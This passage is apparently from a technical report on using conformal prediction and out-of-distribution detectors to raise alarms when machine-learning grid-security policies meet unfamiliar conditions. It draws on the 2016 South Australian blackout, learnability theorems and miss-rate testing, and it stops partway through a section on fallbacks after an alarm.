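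In *Conformalized Prediction of Post-Fault Voltage Trajectories*, Mollaali, Zufferey and colleagues (2024) predict how the voltage at one bus will change after a fault. Their neural network takes the voltage before the fault, during it and for a fraction of a second afterwards, and predicts a band for the rest of the trajectory. On the 39-bus grid, the bands were meant to contain 95% of the true values, but those from a network trained on 6,000 trajectories from neighbouring buses contained 76.18%. Further training on 3,000 trajectories from the bus itself raised this to 81.47%. Calibrating on 100 more trajectories from that bus widened the bands and brought coverage close to 95% in most settings.

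The 95% coverage is an average over moments in time and over trajectories. A band could contain 95 of 100 trajectories completely and miss the other five entirely, and those five might be the unstable ones. Applying the first network to a bus it had not trained on changed the conditions, and its coverage was low as a result. But Mollaali and colleagues calibrated on the same bus that they tested, so they did not test the conformal step under a shift.

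An older test comes closer to the decision a security policy has to make. Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues, in *Conformal Predictions for Hybrid System State Classification*, studied hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switching, as a grid does when protection opens a line. Neural networks predicted whether a system could reach an unsafe state, and the researchers accepted a prediction only if its conformal set contained exactly one label. They used 6,000 calibration cases and 10,000 test cases for each of three systems:

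| System | Wrong predictions rejected | All predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Model of a neuron | 31 of 31 | 4.78% |
| Inverted pendulum | 7 of 7 | 0.84% |
| Cruise controller | 5 of 6 | 0.55% |

The rule caught 43 of 44 errors and rejected few predictions. However, Bortolussi and colleagues chose the error level for each system from a plot of the test cases that did not show their true outcomes. A fresh set of cases would therefore have been a stricter test. They did not test the rule under changed conditions.

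They also calculated a "credibility" for each prediction, which is the lowest error level at which its set becomes empty. They took a value near zero as a sign that the case is not representative of the data. But with their score, as with the empty sets above, credibility is low only when the network's confidence is unusually low, so the rule would accept "secure" for the reversed flow.

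## Can a conformal test raise a reliable alarm for an unfamiliar case?

Conformal methods also work with a score that measures how unusual a case is, rather than a classifier's uncertainty among the known labels. Engineers can then choose the false-alarm rate in advance.

### The conformal p-value

The method needs a score s that is higher for stranger cases, and n calibration cases from inside the envelope that played no part in building the score. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse the conformal p-value of a new case x, which is

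p(x) = (1 + number of calibration cases with a score of at least s(x)) / (n + 1)

On the invented grid, the score might be the distance to the nearest training point. If 2 of 99 calibration cases score at least as high as the live case, the live case's p-value is 3/100, or 0.03. The detector raises an alarm when the p-value is at most a chosen level, ε.

For an ordinary case, the chance of an alarm is at most ε, for the same reason as with prediction sets. If the cases are exchangeable and there are no ties, the live score is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks, and an alarm requires one of the ⌊ε(n + 1)⌋ highest. Ties can only raise p, so they add no alarms.

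This proof doesn't depend on what the score measures, so it gives no bound on how many departures the detector misses. With randomly drawn scores, the detector would still have a 1% false-alarm rate at ε = 1%, but it would miss 99% of departures.

The number of calibration cases limits how strict the alarm can be. With 99 cases, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, which a new case gets only if it scores higher than all 99. A level of 0.001 requires at least 999 cases.

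The 1% false-alarm rate, like conformal coverage, is only an average over possible calibration sets. Bates and colleagues use an earlier result that the rate for a single set follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is ε(n + 1) rounded down. With 99 calibration cases and a 1% level, about one set in seven has a rate above 2%, and one in twenty has a rate above 3%. With 999 cases, only about one in 200 has a rate above 2%.

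Engineers who have only one calibration set can raise every p-value enough to make the bound hold for, say, 90% of calibration sets, but the detector then misses more departures. With 1,000 calibration cases, one such correction raises the smallest p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046.

### Eighty-eight false alarms a year

Checking the grid every hour means 8,760 checks a year, and a 1% false-alarm rate gives about 88 false alarms. Suppose departures occur in 0.1% of hours, or about nine hours a year, and the detector catches 80% of them. That gives about seven correct alarms, so only about 7% of all alarms are correct.

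Whether this is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. A control room can easily run two extra simulations a week, but it can't change the output of its power stations that often in response to false alarms. Checking every five minutes would leave the percentage the same but raise the number of false alarms to about 1,050 a year, nearly three a day. The nine hours may also belong to a single event, in which case the operator gets 88 false alarms for one departure.

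The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.08% for half the alarms to be real. Reaching that rate takes about 1,250 calibration cases, and the detector would then probably catch fewer than 80% of departures.

Bates and colleagues also prove that engineers can limit the share of false alarms with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values of m cases, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most kq/m, and flags the k cases with the smallest p-values. On average, at most a share q of the flagged cases are ordinary. But if a batch of 1,000 hours contains one departure and q is 10%, the departure needs a p-value of 0.0001. A p-value that small requires 9,999 calibration cases, which is more than a year of hourly states. The procedure also can't be run until the whole batch is in, so it is better suited to reviewing past answers than to raising a live alarm.

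### What the score should measure

The score can be the **average distance** to the nearest few training cases. With suitable weights, this would flag the combination of 950 MW and 55% wind, but it has the problem of averaging over thousands of measurements. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) used deep support vector data description, which trains a neural network to map all ordinary inputs close to one central point. The score is the distance from that point, so the detector doesn't have to search the training data during operation.

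Another choice is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. To do this well, it has to learn how the measurements depend on one another, for instance that neighbouring voltages rise and fall together. If a live case breaks such a relationship, the rebuilt version differs from the original. However, the autoencoder may rebuild an unfamiliar case almost exactly if the case keeps the usual relationships. This could happen with the reversed flow if the flows on all the lines simply change sign.

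The third is prediction error, the difference between a predicted and an observed value. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives it as a standard score. A policy that predicts critical clearing times can't use its own error, because finding the true value takes a full simulation. But if a model predicts the next minute's voltages, its error can be measured a minute later. This error can rise when the system's behaviour changes, even if every measurement is in its usual range. For example, if a power station has stopped regulating voltage, voltages will no longer respond to changes in load as the model predicts.

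### Combining successive readings

A departure may make each reading only mildly unusual, so detectors often combine several. Fisher's method multiplies their p-values. If m independent p-values have the product t, and L = −ln t, the combined p-value is

t × (1 + L + L²/2! + … + Lᵐ⁻¹/(m − 1)!)

Three readings with p-values of 0.05, 0.06 and 0.07 combine to 0.0095, which is low enough for an alarm at the 1% level.

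Successive grid readings are rarely independent, though. Suppose five readings taken a minute apart are nearly identical, each with a p-value of 0.098. Fisher's method combines them to just under 0.01. An ordinary state gets a p-value of 0.098 or lower about one time in ten, so the false-alarm rate would be nearly 10% instead of the intended 1%. Spacing the readings further apart reduces the problem but delays the alarm. *Conformal Anomaly Detection on Spatio-Temporal Observations with Missing Data* (Xu and Xie, 2021) presents a detector for traffic flow that doesn't require exchangeability but controls false alarms only approximately.

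Even independent readings have related p-values if the detector compares them all with the same calibration set. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every live reading looks more unusual than it is. Bates and colleagues calculated that a Fisher test at the 5% level, with three times as many readings as calibration cases, raises false alarms 20.5% of the time in large samples. For the unluckiest tenth of calibration sets, the rate exceeds 71.7%. Their corrected threshold accounts for the shared calibration set but not for correlated readings.

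### Betting against normal conditions

A conformal martingale tracks the balance of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets that the readings are unusual. Each reading multiplies the balance by a factor that averages at most 1 under ordinary conditions. One such factor is 0.5/√p, where p is the reading's p-value. It equals 5 for a p-value of 0.01, 1 for 0.25, and 0.5 for 1. Three readings in a row with p-values of 0.01 raise the balance from 1 to 125.

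If the p-values are independent, Ville's inequality limits the chance that the balance ever reaches 1/α to α. A detector that raises an alarm when the balance reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm over its whole life, whereas the hourly test raises 88 false alarms a year.

Under ordinary conditions, however, this gambler slowly loses money, which delays the alarm. After 100 readings the balance is typically about four billionths of a unit, and it would then take 15 readings at 0.01 to reach 100, instead of three. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) reduces this delay by dividing the initial unit among many gamblers, one starting at each reading, so those who start after the change have no earlier losses to recover.

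In one test, the scores shifted by one standard deviation after 4,000 ordinary readings. The new method detected 90% of such shifts within 72 readings, compared with 245 for an earlier method. With hourly readings, that is three days instead of ten. Liu and colleagues also prove that any detector with a lifetime limit on false alarms must become slower the longer it runs, though its delay need only grow logarithmically with running time.

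Older martingale tests add each new reading to the reference set, so after a change, the new readings gradually fill that set and begin to look ordinary. Keeping the calibration set fixed avoids this but makes the p-values depend on one another. Kuang and Xia (2026) calculated this dependence exactly in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*. With 99 calibration scores, an ordinary reading has a 1% chance of exceeding them all. If it does, the next reading's chance of doing so rises to 2/101, or about 2%, because the highest calibration score was probably low. Their gambler bets against these corrected probabilities, which keeps the lifetime limit on false alarms valid.

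They also prove that a small calibration set limits detection no matter how long the detector runs. More live readings improve the estimate of what the grid is doing now, but not of what it did before. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and shift by a fifth of a standard deviation. With 99 calibration scores and a 1% lifetime limit, no method that works for every possible distribution can detect the shift with a probability above 37%.

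A betting test can also miss a change it wasn't designed to detect. One of Kuang and Xia's tests checks whether scores are higher or lower than before. It almost never detected a change within 1,000 readings when the scores spread 50% wider around the same average. Another version, which compares the tails with the centre, nearly always did.

### Tests on simulated roads

Much of the early evidence on live conformal alarms comes from driving. Cai and Koutsoukos simulated a car approaching a stopped vehicle at 90 to 100 km/h. A neural network estimated the distance from camera images, and a controller applied the brakes. They trained the network in light rain, up to 20 on the simulator's 100-point scale, and used 2,040 further images for calibration. In 92 of the 200 test runs, the rain rose above 20 during the approach. In one of these, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 metres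 and the car crashed.

Two detectors, one using an autoencoder and the other using the distance from a central point, were tested at six settings each. Neither missed any of the 92 departures, and no setting produced more than two false alarms in the 108 ordinary runs. The average detection delay was between 12 and 21 frames, or roughly 0.6 to 1 second.

The false-alarm result is weaker than it looks. Cai and Koutsoukos searched for alarm thresholds that kept the average delay below 25 frames, so the low false-alarm rate doesn't follow from the conformal bound. The ordinary run they published lasted seven seconds. If that is typical, 108 runs total about 13 minutes of driving, far too little to predict how many false alarms would occur in a year.

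Another test used black lines painted on the simulated road to mislead a self-driving controller. The detectors detected the lines in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69 of them. The other 36 alarms correctly identified an unfamiliar road that did not cause a crash.

In *CODiT*, Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) looked for departures that appear only in the order of events. If a camera freezes, each image still looks normal. They altered windows of 16 frames, for example by playing them backwards, shuffling them or doubling the speed. They trained a network on normal driving to identify the alteration, and used its error as the score. The detector repeats the alteration and scoring 20 times for each window and combines the p-values with Fisher's method. For the weather tests, they calibrated on 13 drives in clear weather, using one window from each drive at a time to keep the windows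 independent.

| Departure | Windows detected, with 10% false alarms | Average delay, with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 98.1% | 0 windows |
| Night | 94.6% | 1.4 windows |
| Snow | 86.5% | 0 windows |

The detection rates are high, but so are the false-alarm rates. A 10% false-alarm rate would mean 876 false alarms a year on a grid checked hourly.

Kaur and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate for a single window is no higher than the chosen level. Their proof treats the 20 p-values as independent, but all 20 come from the same window, so an ordinary window that is slightly odd could get many low values at once. Separately, they acknowledge that the bound covers a whole sequence of windows only if each window has its own calibration set, and they reused one set to save time. In a check on real driving data, the average false-alarm rate still matched the chosen level.

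### Tests on grid models

Xiao and Zhou (2025), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection for Data-Driven Dynamic Models in Power Systems*, applied the central-point method to grid simulation. Engineers increasingly replace parts of a simulation model, such as a wind farm's inverters, with neural networks trained on data, and one inaccurate network can spoil the whole simulation. Xiao and Zhou gave each learned component its own detector, which takes into account the component's trajectories over time and how it was trained. In their case studies, the detectors raised real-time alarms that identified the inaccurate component, without needing the true trajectories. This is more useful to an operator than a general warning that the grid looks unusual. However, the detectors don't measure the component's error directly, so engineers would have to check for each new component that a high score corresponds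 to a large error.

In *Learning to Test*, Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2026) check whether a batch of cases contains too many unstable ones. They train a network to condense operating conditions into a few numbers that preserve information about stability. They then mix stable and unstable calibration cases, keeping the share of unstable ones acceptable, and raise an alarm if the live batch differs too much from every such mixture. The method isn't strictly conformal, because its false-alarm bound holds only approximately unless the calibration set is very large.

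The experiment on the 39-bus grid used 12,852 simulated trajectories and allowed up to 5% of cases to be unstable. All the tests in the table had a target false-alarm rate of 10%.

| What the test compares | False alarms when all cases are stable | Misses when 20% are unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Raw measurements | 1% | 18% |
| A classifier's stability predictions | 100% | 0% |
| Features trained only to reconstruct trajectories | 11% | 0% |
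| Features from the full method | 10% | 1% |

The classifier probably reached 100% because of how Zheng and colleagues used it. They tested for any difference from the baseline data, in which 5% of cases were unstable, so a drop to zero also raised an alarm. The full method did very well, but no better than features trained only to reconstruct trajectories.

Zheng and colleagues assume that stable and unstable cases each keep the same distribution of features. This experiment met that assumption by design, because it changed only the share of unstable cases. A new topology could change the features of stable cases, and the 39-bus test doesn't cover that. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because, as Zheng and colleagues show, two systems can produce identical baseline data even though only one is safe under the new conditions.

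### Harmful and harmless changes

An alarm for every unusual case wastes effort if the policy still works. Zheng and colleagues tested for such alarms on a simulated spring and a simulated pendulum, under changed conditions that left both systems safe enough. A test on the raw inputs raised an alarm every time. Their method raised one in 14% of runs for the spring and 13% for the pendulum, close to the 10% target.

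*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes two other ways to separate harmful changes from harmless ones. Amoukou and colleagues (2024) train a second model to estimate the first model's errors, and raise an alarm when the estimate grows. This method needs no true outcomes during operation, but the second model was also trained on past cases and can leave its own envelope. If it treats the reversed flow as an easy case, it will estimate a low error there.

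Prinster and colleagues (2025) use weighted conformal martingales, which adapt to mild changes in the inputs but raise an alarm when the inputs change drastically or when the same inputs begin to lead to different outcomes. On a grid, adapting to mild changes could prevent many of the false alarms caused by ordinary seasonal changes. Recognising changed outcomes would still take full simulations of some live states.

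The most direct approach is to monitor the policy's losses. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a harmful shift as one that makes performance excessively worse than under normal conditions, and tests for it using the average loss since monitoring began. Such an average can hide a recent failure that follows a long period of good results. Suppose a policy has been wrong in 2% of cases for 4,000 hours, and a departure then raises its error rate to 50%. If the engineers tolerate an average of 5%, the departure would have to last about 267 hours, or 11 days, to push the average over that limit.

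## Which departures go unseen, and can the miss rate be measured?

Except for those that wait for true outcomes, the detectors described so far look for something unusual in the measurements. They can't catch a case where the measurements look ordinary and only the outcome is different, as in the South Australian blackout of 2016.

### South Australia, September 2016

On 28 September 2016, a storm left about 850,000 customers in South Australia without power. AEMO's *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), the final report of Australia's energy market operator, reconstructs the event. Two tornadoes some 170 km apart damaged three high-voltage lines, and the resulting short circuits made the voltage dip six times within two minutes. Wind turbines are designed to ride through a dip, which means staying connected and then returning to their previous output. But the control software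 on many turbines allowed only a set number of dips in two minutes:

| Wind farms | Dips allowed | Dips the turbines responded to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five farms, including Hallett | 2 | 3 | Most turbines disconnected |
| Hornsdale and the two Snowtown farms | 5 | 6 | Turbines stopped |
| Waterloo | 10 | 6 | Turbines kept running |

A ninth farm cut its output for a different reason. Together the nine lost 456 MW, a quarter of the state's demand, in under seven seconds. Imports from Victoria rose to replace the lost power until protection equipment disconnected the overloaded link, and the state's grid collapsed.

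AEMO had not known about the limits, which were missing from every simulation model it had received for the affected farms. It checked ride-through mainly by comparing recordings of real faults with simulations, because causing short circuits on purpose would endanger the network, and no recorded fault had revealed the problem. The wind farms may not have broken any rule. AGL, which ran some of them, said its farms had performed according to their design and the official performance standards.

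Just before the lines failed, AEMO's real-time tools showed a secure grid. When AEMO later simulated the storm with the turbines riding through all six dips, as the submitted models predicted, the grid stayed stable and connected to Victoria. A policy trained on those models would therefore very probably have classified the grid as secure that afternoon, and a referral to full simulation would have confirmed the wrong classification.

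A detector that counted faults might have flagged five in 87 seconds as unusual. But only about seven seconds passed between the first large loss of wind power and the collapse.

### When the archive is wrong from the start

On the invented grid, someone changed a protection setting after the policy was trained. In South Australia, the limits already existed, but the simulator omitted them. If engineers had used that simulator to build an archive, comparing new cases with old ones would not have exposed the error, because the same simulator would have labelled both.

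Conformal methods don't remove this problem. If engineers calibrate on simulated outcomes, the coverage applies only to the simulator's output. Suppose a prediction set contains the simulated outcome 90% of the time, and the simulated outcome differs from the real grid's in 5% of cases. The set then contains the real outcome at least 85% of the time. But nobody knows how often the two really differ, and they could differ far more often in a storm with repeated faults.

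A simulator has its own studied envelope, the situations in which someone has compared it with reality. Turbines that ride through one or two voltage dips provide no evidence about whether they would ride through a third. Some errors are also too odd to model in advance. At one South Australian wind farm, AEMO traced the unexpected behaviour of voltage-control equipment to current sensors connected with reversed polarity.

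The list of contingencies was incomplete too. AEMO did not consider it credible that the network would lose several lines in high winds, partly because that had never happened there. After the blackout, the network's owner said one of the failed lines could withstand gusts of only 106 km/h, although the forecast that morning was for up to 120 km/h. The winds that hit the towers were much stronger than either figure.

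AEMO concluded that adding those line losses to the list would not have changed how it ran the grid that day. Adding the turbines' limits to the models would not have been enough either if engineers still simulated one fault at a time, because a single dip never reaches a limit of two dips. They would have needed to simulate the right sequence of faults with a model that included those limits.

Most of the affected farms soon raised their limits. On 3 March 2017, the five farms that had previously allowed only two dips rode through three severe faults in two seconds. But that day's near miss involved gas generators, according to the head of the market operator, whose remarks the treasurer quoted to the Parliament of South Australia (2017). Coal and gas generators had also failed to ride through earlier disturbances, and the operator's head blamed complex control software in every case. So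 the same kind of hidden behaviour can recur in different equipment.

### Why every detector has a blind spot

If departures have the same distribution of inputs as ordinary cases, a detector that uses only those inputs will flag the same share of both. If its false-alarm rate is 1%, it will miss 99% of departures.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that a detector can fail even when the inputs do change. Let P be the distribution of ordinary cases, and let the detector give each case x a score φ(x). If different cases can share a score, then for some distributions Q other than P, the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold, so the detector does no better than chance.

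The proof constructs Q by keeping the distribution of scores the same and changing how often each case occurs among those with the same score. For example, suppose the flow on the invented grid's corridor is 300, 400, 600 or 700 MW, each a quarter of the time, and the score is the distance from 500 MW. Conditions then change so that the flow is only 600 or 700 MW, each half the time. Both before and after the change, the score is 100 half the time and 200 the other half, so an alarm at any score above 150 still goes off half the time.

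A detector that used the flow itself as its score could detect this change, but it would miss a change in wind share that left the flow unchanged. The theorem shows that each detector misses some change, but not that any single change escapes every detector, as the altered protection setting does.

The result is also less damaging for the studied envelope because Q, in the proof, contains only cases that already occur under P, in different proportions. A policy that engineers have checked on all of those cases may still be right. But an unstudied state can go undetected in the same way if it shares a score with a studied one. For example, if the score is the distance from 500 MW, a flow of 700 MW gets the same score with one corridor line out as with every line in service.

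Zhang and colleagues also identify a situation in which detection would be perfect. If ordinary cases and departures never share an input, and the detector uses the true probability density of ordinary cases, that density is zero for every departure and positive for every ordinary case. Real detectors have to estimate the density, and the estimate can be badly wrong. In one test, a model trained on pictures of clothing had an AUROC of 0.097 for detecting handwritten digits, meaning it nearly always scored the digits as more ordinary than the clothing. When the researchers also trained it to give digits a low probability, the AUROC rose to 1.000 and the model described clothing almost as well as before. The network was therefore able to separate digits from clothing, but it needed examples of digits in training to do so.

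### Can a detector learn from ordinary cases alone?

Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), asked whether more ordinary data would eventually produce a good detector. They call detection learnable if, as the training data grow, the average error of a program trained only on ordinary cases approaches the lowest that its family of rules allows. This must happen at a guaranteed rate for every combination of ordinary cases and departures under consideration.

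Let α be the share of departures among live cases. For a rule h, let R_in(h) be its error on ordinary cases, including false alarms, and R_out(h) its error on departures. The overall error is

R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)

Fang and colleagues show that detection can be learnable only if, for every α,

min R_α(h) = (1 − α) min R_in(h) + α min R_out(h)

where each minimum (strictly, the greatest lower bound) is taken over all the rules in the family. The program's training data contain no information about α, so it must choose the same rule whatever α is. Its expected error is therefore a straight line when plotted against α. If the lowest possible error bends, no straight line can follow it.

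The altered protection setting is the simplest example. Suppose every case, before and after the change, is at 700 MW and 20% wind, and a share α of the cases come from after the change. A rule that never raises an alarm has an error of α, and one that always does has an error of 1 − α. The lowest possible error is the smaller of the two, which rises to 0.5 and then falls as α goes from 0 to 1. The condition would require it to be zero throughout, because each rule makes no errors on one of the two groups.

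From this condition, Fang and colleagues derive three negative results:

- **Overlapping inputs.** Detection is not learnable if ordinary cases and departures overlap, and the family's lowest error on each group separately is zero.
- **Every possible departure.** If nothing restricts the ordinary cases or the departures, detection is not learnable for any family with at least two different ways of dividing cases into familiar and unfamiliar.
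- **Separate inputs.** Detection can still be unlearnable when the two groups never overlap. This happens if the family can flag any given case, has a rule that accepts infinitely many cases (or rules that accept ever more), and has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases that a family can divide in every possible way.

The last result is the most surprising because a detector can fail even when ordinary flows and departures do not overlap. A detector might accept one continuous range of flows and flag everything else. If ordinary flows are 300 and 700 MW and departures are at 500 MW, any range that includes both ordinary flows also includes the departures. Allowing two ranges solves this case, but not one where ordinary flows are 300, 500 and 700 MW and departures are at 400 and 600 MW. However many ranges the engineers allow, the detector fails if departures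 split the ordinary flows into more groups than there are ranges.

Detection becomes learnable again under some restrictions, such as having a finite number of possible inputs and a large enough neural network. Grid measurements have finitely many possible values because meters round their readings, but the number of possible states is so large that this is little practical help.

Another is a guaranteed gap between ordinary cases and departures. Suppose that departures are always more than 50 MW from any ordinary flow, and that the range from 0 to 1,000 MW is divided into 20 cells of 50 MW. Once the archive has a case in every cell that ordinary operation visits, an alarm that sounds when a flow is more than 50 MW from the nearest stored case will catch every departure and raise no false alarms. With many inputs there are far more cells, though ordinary operation visits only a tiny fraction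 of them. Engineers would still need to know that the gap exists.

The most general restriction applies when inputs are bounded and the ordinary cases come from a finite number of possible distributions. In that setting, detection is learnable exactly when a single rule can be nearly the best on both the ordinary cases and every departure under consideration. Engineers must decide which departures to consider before they can check this.

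In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) found similar barriers for AUROC. AUROC doesn't depend on how common departures are, so these problems don't seem to arise only because the program doesn't know that share.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They point out that detection works reasonably well in practice, and distinguish uniform from non-uniform learnability. Roughly, uniform learnability requires one amount of data to be enough in every situation, while non-uniform learnability lets the amount vary with the situation. Several of the negative results become positive if only non-uniform learnability is required. This may still not tell an engineer when they have collected enough data, because the amount depends on facts about the grid that they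 don't know.

The theorems rule out a detector that is guaranteed to catch every departure, but they don't show whether a particular detector will fail on a particular grid. Engineers have to test that, and any miss rate they measure applies only to the kinds of departure they tested.

### Holding out whole topologies and periods

To measure misses, engineers need known departures. They can create some by training the policy and detector on only part of the archive, then check whether the cases they left out raise alarms. To test an unfamiliar topology, they should leave out every state with that topology. They also have to keep those states out of the calibration set and any decision about features or thresholds. Balachandran's correction shows how misleading a test can be when a supposedly unfamiliar class was in the training data.

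A random split is unsuitable for data recorded every hour. If engineers set aside a random 20% of the hours for testing, 96% of the test states have at least one neighbouring hour in the training data, so many will be near-copies of stored states. On the Slovenian grid, removing the neighbouring hours raised the case-matching system's average error by more than three-quarters.

This leakage also distorts the alarm threshold. Near-copies make ordinary test cases look familiar, so engineers can choose a very sensitive threshold without seeing many false alarms. If the live archive is less up to date, ordinary states will be further from their nearest stored case and false alarms will increase. Engineers will then have to make the detector less sensitive, and it will miss more departures than the test suggested.

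Holding out a whole period, such as the last two months, reduces leakage and shows how the system performs in a new season. Engineers should also leave a gap of at least several hours between the training and test periods. Because the held-out period contains an unknown mixture of ordinary states and departures, this test measures false alarms and wrong answers better than it measures misses. A full evaluation needs both kinds of hold-out.

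### Near and far departures

A detector's miss rate depends heavily on how much the test departures differ from ordinary inputs. Fang and colleagues call departures "far" if their inputs are more than some fixed distance from the ordinary ones. A common far test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, for training and handwritten digits as the departures. A "near" test uses departures with similar subjects or style, such as the photographs of other things in CIFAR-100. On the invented grid, a reversed flow of 600 MW would be a far departure, and a flow of 1,010 MW would be a near one.

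The labels "near" and "far" are partly a matter of convention. Fang and colleagues list digits against clothing as a near test, though people can easily tell the two apart. Far departures are not always easy to detect. Zhang and colleagues cite models trained on CIFAR-10 that rated photographs of house numbers as more ordinary than CIFAR-10's own images of animals and vehicles.

Benchmark scores therefore vary widely, with AUROC ranging from below chance to 0.998 in the experiments described earlier. The highest score is little evidence of how well a detector would recognise a new grid topology.

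A high AUROC can also hide a high miss rate, because an operator can tolerate only a few false alarms. If the scores of ordinary cases and of departures follow bell curves with the same spread, the relationship is:

| AUROC | Departures missed at 5% false alarms | Departures missed at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 75% | 91% |
| 0.95 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 17% |

Even with an AUROC of 0.95, a detector misses half of the departures at a 1% false-alarm rate if its scores inside and outside the envelope follow bell curves of equal width. Real scores rarely follow bell curves exactly, so a test should report the miss rate at the false-alarm rate the control room will use.

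### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a detector catches all 60 departures in a test. If its true miss rate were 5%, it would still do this with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, so the test can't comfortably rule out a miss rate near 5%. After n independent trials without a miss, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Sabot and colleagues apply the approximate form of this limit, 3/n, to insecure conditions.

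| Independent trials, none missed | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A single miss in 60 trials would raise the limit from 4.9% to about 7.7%.

The calculation assumes independent trials, and 60 states from one topology are nothing like independent. If the detector recognises that a certain line is open, it will probably do so in all 60 states, and if it doesn't, it may miss them all. The test then provides little more information about other topologies than a single trial would. Ten states from each of six topologies are worth somewhere between 6 and 60 trials. A standard formula for the effective number is

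n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of cases, m is the number per topology, and ρ is the correlation between results within a topology. If ρ is 0.8, the 60 cases are worth about seven independent ones, and the upper limit is about 34%.

The upper limit on the miss rate depends on what counts as one trial, which can be hard to decide. Suppose engineers tested a distance-based detector on the Slovenian archive by holding out each of the 1,785 topologies in turn, and it never missed one. Treating every topology as an independent trial would put the limit at 0.17%. But many of those topologies may differ by only a line or two and come from the same few days. Counting each of the roughly 30 weeks in the archive as one trial would put the limit at 9.5%. The second figure is safer to give an operator because it doesn't treat a week of similar switching as dozens of separate successes.

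### The part that testing cannot reach

Even thousands of independent trials would measure the miss rate only for the kinds of departure that engineers thought to include. The overall miss rate also depends on how common the departures the detector cannot see are. Suppose a tenth of all departures leave the detector's inputs unchanged. The detector cannot tell these from normal operation, so with a 1% false-alarm rate it flags 1% of them and misses 99%. Its overall miss rate is then at least 9.9%, even if it catches every other departure.

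Nobody can measure that tenth in advance. Past incidents might help, but serious ones are rare. AEMO lists only three earlier occasions, in 1999, 2004 and 2005, when a loss of generation in South Australia led to the loss of the link with Victoria. Less serious surprises would be more informative if operators compared every recorded fault with the simulator's prediction and counted the disagreements.

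Engineers can still estimate how much harm a particular invisible change would do. They can alter one hidden assumption in a copy of the simulator, such as the number of dips that turbines tolerate, then rerun the stored states and count how many "secure" answers become wrong. The rerun has to include sequences of faults, or a limit on repeated dips will appear harmless. If a setting matters, the grid operator can ask its owner for the current value and add it to the policy's inputs, so that a simple comparison would reveal any change. This would not have worked for every wind farm in South Australia, because six months after the blackout, two wind farm operators had not answered AEMO's question about repeated dips and a third said it could not provide the information.

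## What should happen after an alarm, and how early must it come?

After a detector catches a departure, the case still needs an answer. An alarm helps only if a better answer than the policy's is available in time, so how early the alarm must come depends on the fallback.

### Four fallbacks

Suppose the invented grid's detector raises an alarm at 950 MW and 55% wind, the combination the engineers never studied. Full simulation is the only fallback that calculates whether this state is secure, but it takes time. It also repeats any error in the simulator that labelled the archive, so it would not have helped in South Australia.

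The operator could instead cut the flow to a conservative fixed limit of 500 MW. This needs no calculation, but if the power stations can shift 20 MW a minute, the cut takes more than 22 minutes, and every false alarm costs money. It is also not always obvious which action is safe. Before the Iberian blackout, the steps that calmed the oscillations also left the grid more prone to high voltage.

A simpler controller could also take over, such as a fixed rule that engineers have proved safe over a known range. The handover must happen while the system is still within that range. If the proof covers flows up to 1,000 MW, and the flow is at 950 MW and rising by 10 MW a minute, the handover has to happen within five minutes, because above 1,000 MW neither controller has been checked.

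A human can get information that none of these programs has, for instance by phoning a power station. But people need time to understand the situation before they can help.

### How long a referral takes

One time-domain simulation of a large system can take up to 56 seconds (Bugaje, Cremer and Strbac, 2023, *Generating quality datasets for real-time security assessment*). The Slovenian archive has up to 172 faults per state. At 56 seconds each, simulating all 172 takes about 2 hours 40 minutes on one processor. With 100 processors, the operator has the results in 112 seconds, because the last 72 runs start after the first 100 finish. With 172 processors, it takes 56 seconds, and adding more doesn't shorten that unless the program can split a single run.

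These figures assume one run per fault, which is enough to show whether the grid survives a fault of a given length. Finding the critical clearing time by bisection takes about eight runs per fault, which must be done in sequence because each depends on the previous result. That would take about 13 minutes on 100 processors, and seven and a half minutes even with one processor per fault.

Referrals can also pile up. The Slovenian screen sent 81% of hourly states to full simulation. At 56 seconds a run, a single processor would receive an average of 2.2 hours of work every hour, so the backlog would keep growing. Three processors could keep up, but each study would take 54 minutes.

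The simulation is only one part of the delay. Suppose that the detector needs two minutes to confirm a departure, the simulation takes two more, the operator takes five to decide, and the reduction to 500 MW takes 22. The grid then has to survive for 31 minutes after the departure begins. Faster computers could save at most a minute or two. Starting to reduce the flow while the simulation is still running would save more, but some of the reductions would be unnecessary.

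### An adviser can wait, but a controller must act

When an adviser abstains, the operator still has the last full study and the existing plan. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, describes machine learning in this advisory role in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), as decision support that gives operators insights and recommendations.

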